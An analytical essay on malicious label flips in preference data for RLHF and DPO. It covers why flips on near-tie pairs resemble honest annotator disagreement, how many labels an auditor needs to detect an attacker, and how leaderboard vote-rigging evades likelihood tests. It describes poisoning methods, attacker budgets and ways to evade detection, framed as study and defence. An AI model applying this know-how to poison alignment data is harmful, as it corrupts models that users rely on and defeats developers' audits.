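# Malicious label flips on near-tie preference comparisons and their resemblance to honest disagreement

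## Preference comparisons, near-ties and label flips

Developers of language models use preference comparisons to learn which answers people like. A preference comparison, or pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, and an annotator says which answer is better. The recorded choice is the label. Developers train models on large collections of these labels, which shape how a chatbot talks and what it refuses to do. Anyone who wants the chatbot to behave differently therefore has a motive to tamper with the labels. The simplest way is a label flip, which reverses the recorded choice so that the losing answer counts as the winner.

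A label in favour of gibberish over a correct, polite answer stands out, but when two answers are almost equally good, honest annotators split, and a deliberately falsified label looks like one more difference of opinion. This reasoning rests on several assumptions about annotators, developers' checks and training, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

### From labels to a trained model

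*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the technique, describes how companies collect preference labels. An annotator reads two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, but the eight-point scale in early work by the AI company Anthropic has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one answer. Developers often reduce the mark to a binary label before training. The label is then the same whether the annotator thought answer A was marginally better or far better, so a single label does not show how close the call was unless the developer keeps the original marks.

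*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as sources of labels besides ordinary annotators. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The classic way to use the labels is to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

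P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55. Scores of 6.2 and 6.0 lead to the same prediction, because only the difference counts. If A scores 3.2 and B still scores 1.0, the probability rises to 0.90.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. The developer adjusts the network to give the recorded labels as high a probability as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label. If 55 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting score difference for that pair alone is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The 45 dissenting labels help determine this number, and a developer who discarded them as mistakes would get a reward model far too confident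 that A is better.

Once the reward model exists, the developer scores the language model's (the policy's) answers with it and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, calculates an answer's reward from the policy itself, as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy now gives the answer and the probability the starting model gave it. (A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards.) If β is 0.1 and the policy has made A 7.4 times as likely as before and left B unchanged,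 the implied reward difference is 0.1 × ln 7.4, which is again 0.2. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a predicted 55 percent chance that A is preferred. Each training update raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a larger step when the policy currently ranks the pair against the label. Tampered labels can affect the model with or without a separate reward model, since both methods fit the same formula to the same labels.

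The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model's single score for each response as a stand-in for whatever criteria annotators used on the pairs they saw, and does not assume that human values lie on one scale. The model describes a 55–45 split as noise around a small difference in quality, but two groups of those sizes with firm, opposite preferences would produce the same split.

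### Near-ties and clear pairs

The preference probability of a pair, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn honest annotator picks the answer that most honest annotators prefer, so it lies between one half and one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and equals ln(p/(1−p)). A near-tie is a pair with p close to one half, and a clear pair is one on which honest annotators mostly agree.

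| | Near-tie | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probability p | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Reward gap | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Honest annotators in 100 who choose the more popular answer | 55 | 90 |
| Honest annotators in 100 who choose the other answer | 45 | 10 |

The values are chosen for convenience, and no sharp line separates near-ties from clear pairs. For a real pair, an auditor has to estimate the preference probability p from the labels, and a handful of labels gives only a rough estimate. Three honest annotators who judge independently will all agree on the near-tie about 26 percent of the time (0.55³ + 0.45³) and on the clear pair only about 73 percent of the time, so a unanimous vote may well come from a near-tie.

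### What makes a flip malicious

A malicious flip is a label that someone deliberately reverses to change what the trained model learns. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) formalize this by writing each label as +1 or −1 and having the attacker change the sign on a chosen set of comparisons. The prompts, answers and dataset size stay the same. The paper contrasts this with data injection, where the attacker adds their own comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator who controls only the label "arguably the most realistic scenario". That seems right for hired annotators, who usually judge material someone else prepared.

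An attacker can gain control over preference labels in several ways. The first described in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is to sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, or to get hired through an outsourcing firm. An attacker can also bribe existing annotators. Where developers gather preferences from ordinary users, an attacker can use fake or compromised accounts, or malware that submits choices from a user's device. Because each method has a cost, studies of the problem usually give the attacker a budget, a maximum number of labels to flip.

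The formal definition also covers the case where every annotator is honest but someone at the vendor or developer with access to the stored dataset later alters labels. An auditor with an untouched copy of the original labels can detect these changes by direct comparison, without statistics. When a dishonest annotator enters a label, there is no honest original to compare it with, so the resemblance to honest disagreement matters mainly in that case.

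A dishonest annotator who wants the less popular answer to win doesn't always have to reverse her judgment. If her private taste is like everyone else's, she would choose that answer anyway 45 times in 100 on the near-tie. On the clear pair, she would have to lie nine times out of ten. In the examples, the attacker always wants the less popular answer to win, and a malicious label is one where the attacker has reversed a judgment to favour that answer.

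Other things besides malice put the same label in the dataset:

- A careless error is a slip by someone who means to report an honest judgment: a misread answer, a click on the wrong button.
- Spam comes from an annotator who does not read the answers and clicks to collect the fee. The labels may be random or follow a habit, such as always picking the answer on the left, but the spammer has no designs on the model.
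- A sincere minority view is the real opinion of one of the 45 (or one of the 10). It is not a mistake of any kind, and a developer who wants to know what people think needs it in the data.

Honest disagreement occurs when annotators who all report their own judgment give different labels. It includes sincere minority views but not malicious flips, although a binary label doesn't show which of the two produced it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish random noise, which they attribute to annotation errors and limited expertise, from flips that an attacker selects to steer the model towards a chosen target. Over many labels, an attacker's flips differ from random errors by having a consistent direction, but sincere minority views can have one too. An annotator who dislikes long answers will consistently vote against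 them in good faith, and over a few hundred labels may look much like an attacker.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that harmful labels can hide among near-ties runs as follows.

1. Honest annotators often disagree on near-ties.
2. On a near-tie, a malicious label is about as probable as an honest one: an honest annotator could easily have given the same label.
3. Audits and detectors judge a label by how improbable it is given other labels.
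4. Flips on near-ties can still change the trained model.

If all four hold, harmful labels can pass as honest disagreement. The attacker then has deniability, meaning that the available evidence isn't enough to tell a malicious label from an honest one.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a near-tie is a pair that divides honest annotators, but it is an open question how many pairs in real datasets are near-ties. The second premise holds for a single label, because 45 in 100 honest annotators would have given the same one. That does not show that an annotator who has submitted five hundred labels, all leaning the same way, is equally hard to detect.

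The third premise describes two families of checks. An agreement audit judges annotators by how often their labels match other annotators' labels or known answers, and outlier detection flags individual labels that look improbable given the rest of the data. Both rely on other labels because, as Wu and colleagues point out, preferences have no ground truth to check against. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang and colleagues instead calculate before training how much flipping each pair's label could change the model, then drop or downweight the pairs with the largest potential effect. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so it doesn't measure whether the label is suspicious. The third premise therefore covers only checks that try to find bad labels, and an attacker who evades all of them may still face a defence that limits the damage without identifying those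 labels.

The fourth premise needs the most evidence, because a label that surprises nobody might also teach the model almost nothing. Wu and colleagues show that a small number of flips can do great harm. In their test on a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, an attacker who flipped 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90, succeeded every time in promoting an answer that the clean reward model had ranked at the bottom. They ran that experiment only once because it took so much computing, and success varied a lot between settings. In two simulated robot-control tasks, flipping 10 percent of the labels worked only a little over half the time. Their attacks also chose pairs for their relation to the target answer, regardless of whether honest annotators would have disagreed about them, so the results apply to flips in general and don't establish whether flips on near-ties can do similar harm.

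In theory, flipping the label on a near-tie can change a training step as much as flipping the label on a clear preference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack*, by Yang and colleagues, studies a simple class of policies in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. When such a policy trains with DPO, flipping one label shifts that pair's contribution to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next training step. The shift is a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features, and does not depend on the preference probability. Two answers can differ greatly in their features, one long and formal, the other short and chatty, and still be nearly tied because what annotators like about each cancels out. Flipping that near-tie shifts the gradient exactly as much as flipping a clear pair with an equally large difference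 in features. For more general policies, Yang and colleagues find that the shift usually also depends on the state of the model, so the result may not carry over unchanged to a large language model.

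## Honest disagreement: its kinds and how often it occurs

Near-ties divide honest annotators by definition, so the first premise depends on two empirical questions: why annotators disagree, and how many real pairs divide them about evenly. The reason matters because an even split can arise in at least three ways, each of which calls for a different response from the developer.

One pair in MultiPref, a public dataset of preference comparisons, has a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose 100 honest annotators split 50–50 on which answer is better.

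Every annotator may be unsure and choose based on whatever she happened to notice. If they saw the same comparison a week later, about half would choose differently. Averaging over many labels smooths out this variation.

The annotators may instead belong to firm camps, with half always preferring the short answer and half always preferring the long one. Collecting more labels won't resolve this disagreement, because the two camps have no shared preference for the labels to reveal. The developer has to pick a side or let users choose.

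Labels can also differ when every annotator thinks the two answers are equally good but has to choose one because the form has no option for a tie. The sensible response to these forced ties is to ask a better question or drop the pair.

### What anonymous labels can reveal

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which of these situations a developer can tell apart from the labels alone. Their result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other theory of how people choose.

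A preference for answer A counts as +1, a preference for answer B as −1, and no preference as 0. If one annotator judged the same pair many times, her responses would have an average, m, and a fraction a of them would express no preference. A member of a camp that firmly prefers one answer has m = 1 or m = −1. An annotator who is unsure and equally likely to choose either answer has m = 0 and a = 0, while one who sees a tie has m = 0 and a = 1.

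Three quantities then describe the whole population's view of the pair:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m over all annotators. It is positive if people lean towards A overall.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B.
- The non-binary mass, α, is the mean of a, or the share of responses that would express no preference if the form allowed it. It lumps together ties, abstentions, refusals to answer and cases where the annotator finds the two answers impossible to compare.

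Most preference datasets record forced choices, often without any link between a label and the person who gave it. Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no preference settles a forced choice with a fair coin. The coin adds nothing to the average in either direction, so the share of labels favouring A is

P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

For a near-tie with preference probability 0.55, μ is therefore 0.10. We can learn only this value from the labels, because neither τ nor α appears in the formula.

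They do face some limits. An annotator who has no preference a fraction a of the time can't have an average further from zero than 1 − a, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over annotators gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Because m lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than |m|, so m² ≤ 1 − a as well. The average of m² equals μ² + τ, and averaging both sides gives

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The paper's central theorem is that these limits cannot be narrowed, because for every combination of τ and α within them, some population of annotators has those values and produces exactly the same labels.

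A 55-45 split in favor of A on a near-tie can come from very different populations of annotators. Every annotator might choose A 55 percent of the time. Or 55 percent of annotators might always choose A, while the rest always choose B. Or perhaps only one annotator in ten has a preference, always for A, and the other nine see a tie and choose at random. Those random choices give A another 45 percent, for a total of 55.

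Collecting more anonymous labels would not separate these populations. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test using only such labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of two matching populations. Fewer responses can be forced ties in the clear pair, at most a fifth, because its preference probability of 0.90 gives a μ of 0.80.

### Asking twice and allowing ties

The developer can find τ by asking annotators the same question twice. If an annotator's two answers are independent apart from her own leanings, their product averages m². The average of m² over annotators is μ² + τ. The developer already knows μ from the ordinary labels and can subtract μ² to get τ.

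The same fact is more convenient to state as disagreement rates. Two labels disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2 if they come from different annotators and (1 − μ² − τ)/2 if they come from the same annotator, a difference of τ/2.

When the split is even, μ is zero and two different annotators disagree half the time, whether they are unsure, belong to firm camps, or are forced to break a tie. A member of a firm camp who gets the question twice gives the same answer both times. An unsure annotator contradicts himself half the time because his first answer doesn't influence his second, and so does someone who settles a tie by coin toss. Repeating the question therefore can't distinguish uncertainty from forced ties.

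Telling those two apart requires a tie option. If annotators can say they have no preference, α is the share who do so, and μ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. A tie option alone can't distinguish unsure annotators from firm camps, because neither group uses it. Determining all three quantities requires both repeats and a tie option.

| Situation behind an even split | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with himself | Choose a tie if offered |
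|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure annotators | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations will fall between these pure cases. Two different annotators disagree on the near-tie 49.5 percent of the time. If repeat questions showed that individual annotators contradict themselves 20 percent of the time, the gap would be 29.5 points and τ would be 0.59, so much of the disagreement would be stable from one occasion to the next.

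Saravanan and colleagues presented this work at a workshop and tested it only on synthetic data generated from their own model. In the simulations, a program had to choose whether to average the labels, personalize the chatbot or ask a better question. It performed close to chance when given only anonymous forced choices. Repeats let it identify the cases that called for personalization, and a tie option let it identify those that called for a better question. It needed both to get all three right.

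A real pair usually gets only a handful of labels, and reaching a reliable decision about a single pair takes far more. For pairs as far from the decision thresholds as the simulated ones, the paper's formulas guarantee the right decision with 95 percent confidence after about 9,100 repeated questions, 36,300 ordinary labels and 570 labels with a tie option. Those formulas cover the worst case, and in the simulations 512 ordinary labels per pair and at most 64 of each other kind were enough. However, the relation between the disagreement gap and τ holds for every pair, so it also holds for averages. An auditor could ask a few repeat questions on each of many pairs and estimate how much of the disagreement across the whole dataset is persistent, without learning the answer for any one pair.

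Real annotators may also break the assumptions. An annotator who remembers her first choice and repeats it will seem to have a firm preference even if she was unsure. The same is true of one who always picks the left-hand answer in a tie, provided the answers appear in the same positions both times. Both habits inflate the estimate of τ.

A high τ also doesn't show why the camps disagree. People may hold different values, or half of them may have misread the instructions in the same way. The model doesn't include attackers, so a dishonest annotator who votes for the same answer both times would count towards persistent disagreement.

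### How often annotators disagree

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Each annotator either declared a tie or said which answer was better, and whether slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia with about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, treating a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

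One study called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref 39 percent of the pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24 percent did. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

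MultiPref's annotators failed to agree unanimously on 39 percent of pairs, but the share of near-ties could be lower or higher than that. Four honest annotators who choose independently between two answers will fail to agree unanimously on 87 percent of near-ties and on 34 percent of clear pairs, where each has a one-in-ten chance of dissenting. If every pair were either a near-tie or a clear pair, near-ties would need to make up only about 9 percent of the dataset to produce the 39 percent rate. If annotators always agreed on every pair that wasn't a near-tie, near-ties would need to make up about 45 percent.

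Even this wide range is rough, because the calculation ignores ties. The definition of divergence also leaves out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, which is where annotators are most likely to be unsure. By these figures, disagreement is common among ordinary paid annotators, and near-ties could make up anything from a modest minority to nearly half of the dataset.

The answer may also depend on whom the developer hires. Each MultiPref pair had four annotators, two ordinary crowdworkers and two domain experts who had passed a screening. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared the two groups. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1 percent of the pairs, so expertise clearly did not produce consensus. That figure includes pairs where one expert preferred a response and the other marked a tie, so the experts chose opposite responses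 less often than that.

Jha compared the two pools on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too, which avoided having to break ties within either pool. The crowd label differed from the expert label on 23.6 percent of these pairs, and on 9.2 percent the crowdworkers chose one answer and the experts the other. In a similar comparison on MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5 percent of 246 cases.

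Chance alone could account for the whole rate of these reversals, so they do not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four annotators come from one population and, in every comparison, each has a 0.82 probability of preferring the same response. If the four are split at random into two groups of two, and the members of each group agree with each other, the two groups will still contradict each other about 9 percent of the time, leaving ties aside.

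All three language models that Jha used as judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is somewhat better evidence of a real difference, but it is not conclusive either, because noisier labels from the experts would have a similar effect. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate evaluation in which human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70 percent of the time.

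Jha found no sign that an auditor could identify the divisive pairs by looking for answers from closely matched models. Crowd and expert majorities diverged on 48 percent of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51 percent of pairs from the most unequal ones. Both figures include pairs on which a pool was split and a tie-breaking rule decided its label. However, the gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers, because a strong model sometimes writes a weak answer.

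Much of this disagreement disappears in averages. The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels, so a developer who saw only that ranking could not tell how often the two pools chose opposite answers.

### Strong preferences on both sides

The numbers so far are consistent with people disagreeing when the choice is close and agreeing when it isn't. If that were right, we could use an annotator's own sense of how close a choice was to identify the pairs where disagreement is normal.

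One test seems to support it. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset in which annotators mark the strength of a preference from 1 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and kept only the cases where at least two other annotators had judged the pair and all of them favoured the same answer. They then checked whether the remaining annotator favoured it too.

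| Average strength of the other annotators' marks | Judgments tested | Held-out annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger judgments predicted more agreement. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95 percent confidence interval about 3.0 to 4.3), and a larger sample of more than 57,000 judgments showed a similar difference. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the perfect scores do not mean everyone agreed about these pairs, because the test includes only cases where the other annotators were unanimous.

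The perfect scores are also suspicious because the middle and top groups together contain 3,929 human judgments and no dissents. If annotators clicked the wrong button once in 500 judgments, we would expect about eight dissents.

Disagreement is also rare in the sample as a whole. The 7,165 judgments came from 2,467 pairs, each with three annotators. A unanimous pair supplies three cases, and a pair that splits two to one supplies only one, when the dissenter is the person set aside. The counts fit exactly if 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 were split, which means annotators disagreed on less than 5 percent of pairs.

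Cleaning before publication could explain both oddities. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which they restored for their own study. If pairs whose marks lay far apart were also dropped from HelpSteer3, a pair with two slight preferences for A and one slight preference for B would remain, but a pair with two strong preferences for A and any preference for B would not. The test would then find perfect agreement on pairs with strong preferences, whatever the annotators had originally thought. An auditor who used a cleaned dataset as the standard for normal disagreement would underestimate how often honest annotators disagree, and so judge dissenters too harshly.

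In the data that Zhang and colleagues restored, annotators quite often have strong and opposite preferences, so disagreement is not limited to pairs that each person finds close. In 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first answer and at least one significantly preferred the second. These cases make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

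When people split about evenly over two answers, the pair is a near-tie, yet each person may see a large difference between the answers. On such a pair, an emphatic vote for either answer is as ordinary as a hesitant one. Not every pair with opposing preferences is a near-tie, since some will split three to one. Strong opposing marks make it more plausible that people hold firm but different views than that they were forced to choose between answers they found about equal, although only asking the same people again could show whether they would repeat their marks.

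### Why annotators disagree

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 more pairs from each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Other causes included formatting, taste in creative writing, and prompts that allowed more than one reading. In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about refusals, such as which of two ways of declining a request was better. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. (A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.) The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

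That conclusion goes a little further than the method allows. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the prompts and answers, and their list has no entry for an annotator who misclicked or never read the answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless or malicious label could usually have been explained as an honest one. The study shows that honest reasons for disagreement are easy to find on these pairs, but it can't show that those reasons produced every label.

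Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, offer a way to decide how much disagreement to expect on a task. They borrow a scale that runs from tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, through tasks that clear guidelines can mostly define, to tasks that depend on a person's background and beliefs, such as recognising political language. A dissenting label is probably a mistake when the answer is observable, but when the answer depends on background and beliefs, it carries information about what people think, although some careless errors are always mixed in.

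Preference comparisons are spread along the whole scale. If the prompt is a sum and only one answer gets it right, a vote for the wrong answer needs an explanation, but a vote either way on the necklace question does not. A developer can move more comparisons towards the observable end by writing stricter instructions, but Kraus and Kroll warn against taking this too far. They describe researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who pursued agreement about violence on television so single-mindedly that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted this classification, even though the raters agreed on it.

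Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive, so it would help if a reward model could identify the divisive pairs, but an ordinary one can't. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on both datasets and took a small predicted difference between two answers as a sign that people would disagree strongly about them. By this measure, the models rated a truly divisive pair as more divisive than a high-agreement pair only 44 to 49 percent of the time, while guessing would achieve 50 percent. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not help. A language model acting as judge also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pair. It chose a winner on 74 percent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 73 percent of those with high agreement.

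Models trained to predict a spread of opinion for each answer, instead of a single score, did somewhat better. The best, which needed the individual scores from HelpSteer2 for training, reached 0.65. This is better than guessing, but the model would still misclassify many divisive pairs as settled.

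## How much a label reveals about the honesty of its author

Honest annotators disagree so often that an auditor can learn little from one dissenting label about the person who gave it. The second premise, that a malicious label on a near-tie is about as probable as an honest one, has three readings. The weakest is that the auditor cannot tell whether a single label is honest. A stronger one is that she cannot tell even from a few hundred labels by one annotator, because the record is too short. The strongest is that no record would be long enough, because honest and dishonest annotators choose their labels in exactly the same way. For a finite record, whether the premise holds depends on how the attacker votes. With unlimited data, it fails against most attackers but holds against one important kind.

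### A single label

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose an attacker is as likely as an honest annotator to prefer each answer, but always votes for the one she likes less. On the near-tie (p = 0.55), she votes for the less popular answer 55% of the time, while an honest annotator does so 45% of the time. A vote for the less popular answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, in favour of the annotator being an attacker.

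How suspicious the auditor should be depends on how common attackers are. If 1 percent of annotators are attackers, the odds that a given annotator is one start at 1 to 99. The label on the near-tie pair multiplies those odds by 1.2, which raises the probability from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. On the clear pair (p = 0.90) the ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, and the probability rises to about 8 percent, so eleven in twelve annotators who cast such a vote would still be honest. When attackers are rare, a single label is not enough to identify one, even on a clear pair. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that a person who screens preference labels by hand cannot reliably pick out the poisoned ones.

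### Several hundred labels

If labels are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. Natural logarithms give a total in units called nats. A likelihood ratio of 100, or about 4.6 nats (ln 100), means that the annotator's record is 100 times as probable from an attacker as from an honest annotator.

The attacker who reverses every judgment votes for the less popular answer with probability p, and each such vote adds ln(p/(1−p)) to the total. With probability 1−p she votes for the more popular answer, and the total falls by the same amount. On average, each of her labels adds

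p·ln(p/(1−p)) − (1−p)·ln(p/(1−p)) = (2p−1)·ln(p/(1−p))

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model. On the near-tie, each label gives an expected 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 nats of evidence, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 230 labels.

| Preference probability p | Expected evidence per label (nats) | Labels needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
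| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.55 | 0.020 | About 230 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | About 9 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | About 3 |

These numbers come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that the auditor knows p and the more popular answer for every pair, that labels are independent, and that she is testing for exactly this pattern of voting. Under those assumptions, no other test on the same labels catches more attackers than the likelihood ratio test at the same rate of false accusations, as Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933.

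When p is near one half, the expected evidence per label is roughly 8(p−½)², so halving the distance from an even split quadruples the number of labels needed, to about 920 at p = 0.525. At exactly one half, flipping a label is like reversing a fair coin toss, so this attacker's labels have the same distribution as honest ones. They are therefore undetectable and do no harm on average.

The figure of 230 is an average, and individual attackers' records will vary by chance. After 230 near-tie labels, about 6 percent of these attackers would still have a record that looked more honest than dishonest. An auditor who wants at most a 1 percent chance of missing an attacker and at most a 1 percent chance of accusing an honest annotator needs about 540 labels.

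A likelihood ratio of 100 may not be enough either. If one annotator in 100 is an attacker, multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 100 leaves the auditor with roughly even odds. To be 100-to-1 confident that this annotator is dishonest, she needs a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which takes about 460 labels. It is not unusual for a hired annotator to produce 500 labels, so the second premise already looks doubtful when applied to an annotator's whole record, at least if the auditor knows as much as these calculations assume.

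### The attacker's pattern of voting

An attacker who reverses every judgment is unusually hard to detect on near-ties. Her own preferences there are nearly random, so her reversed labels are nearly random too.

An attacker who always votes for the less popular answer is much easier to detect. An honest annotator would cast each of those votes with probability 0.45, while the attacker is certain to cast it, so each label multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Six labels raise the ratio to about 120, so detection takes 6 labels instead of 230, even though the pairs are just as close as before.

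This result depends heavily on knowing which answer is less popular, which is hard to know on a near-tie. When p is 0.55, the majority among three honest annotators matches the true majority only 57 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 270 honest labels on that one pair. The attacker also has to identify the minority answer before she can vote for it. Both the attack and the six-label test are therefore more realistic on clear pairs, where two labels are enough for a ratio of 100.

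The auditor also has to be careful about when she starts counting. An honest annotator who labels 500 near-ties has about a 90 percent chance of casting six minority votes in a row at some point. An auditor who searched every annotator's history for such streaks would accuse most of her staff.

The auditor can avoid this by starting the ratio at 1 with each annotator's first label and updating it with every later label. For an honest annotator, the next vote multiplies the ratio by 2.2 with probability 0.45 and otherwise sends it to zero, so its expected value stays the same. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a test martingale if it starts at 1 and is never negative. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the auditor watches. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid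 Inference*, survey methods built on this idea, which stay valid when an analyst monitors data continuously and stops for any reason. The guarantee applies to each honest annotator separately, so among 1,000 of them, as many as ten could still reach 100 by chance.

An attacker with a purpose is more likely to favor a feature, such as brevity. Suppose she always chooses the shorter answer, and the majority prefers the shorter answer on half of these near-ties. She then agrees with the majority on 50 percent of pairs, while an honest annotator agrees on 55 percent. An auditor who looks only at agreement gains 0.005 nats per label and needs about 920 labels to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell the attacker from a spammer who clicks at random, because the spammer also agrees with the majority half the time.

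Sorting the same labels by whether they favor the shorter answer distinguishes the attacker from honest annotators much faster. On these pairs, honest annotators choose the shorter answer half the time and the attacker always does, so each label for the shorter answer doubles the likelihood ratio, and seven take it to 128. The auditor only needs to know how often honest annotators choose the shorter answer overall, not p for each pair.

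The auditor does have to think of testing for length, though. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, but an auditor who tests a thousand can compensate by demanding a ratio of 100,000 for each, which this attacker would reach after 17 labels. Bigger problems are a feature missing from the list and an attacker who pushes her feature only occasionally. If the attacker chooses the shorter answer on one pair in ten and judges the rest honestly, the right test again needs about 920 labels, by which time she has pushed brevity on about 92 pairs.

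How much a suspicious pattern proves also depends on the pairs being compared. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes two annotators in a dataset on reading levels who each clicked the left-hand option all six times. The study's method flagged as abnormal the annotator whose choices matched the overall ranking on three of the six comparisons, and passed the one whose choices matched on five.

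The second number matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. Someone who always clicks left is certain to produce six left clicks. If p were 0.90 on every pair, an honest annotator would produce the specific record with five matches to the ranking with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 17 in favour of a habitual left-clicker. For the record with three matches, the ratio is about 1,370. On near-ties with p = 0.55, the same two records would give ratios of 44 and 66. The auditor can therefore clear one annotator and suspect the other when the pairs have p = 0.90, but on near-ties both annotators seem to favour the left-hand side to a similar degree.

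### What the attacker knows

Auditors have tried likelihood tests on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous answers from two language models. The site ranks the models by these votes, which are much like preference labels. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used the site's data to simulate attackers who always promoted one model, and measured how many votes each could cast before a test detected them.

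One test requires only knowledge of how honest users vote. It calculates how improbable a user's votes would be if that user were honest, compares the result with simulated honest users, and flags anyone in the most improbable 1 percent. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent. Attackers who followed the public ranking on those comparisons easily avoided detection, because most of their votes then looked like everyone else's.

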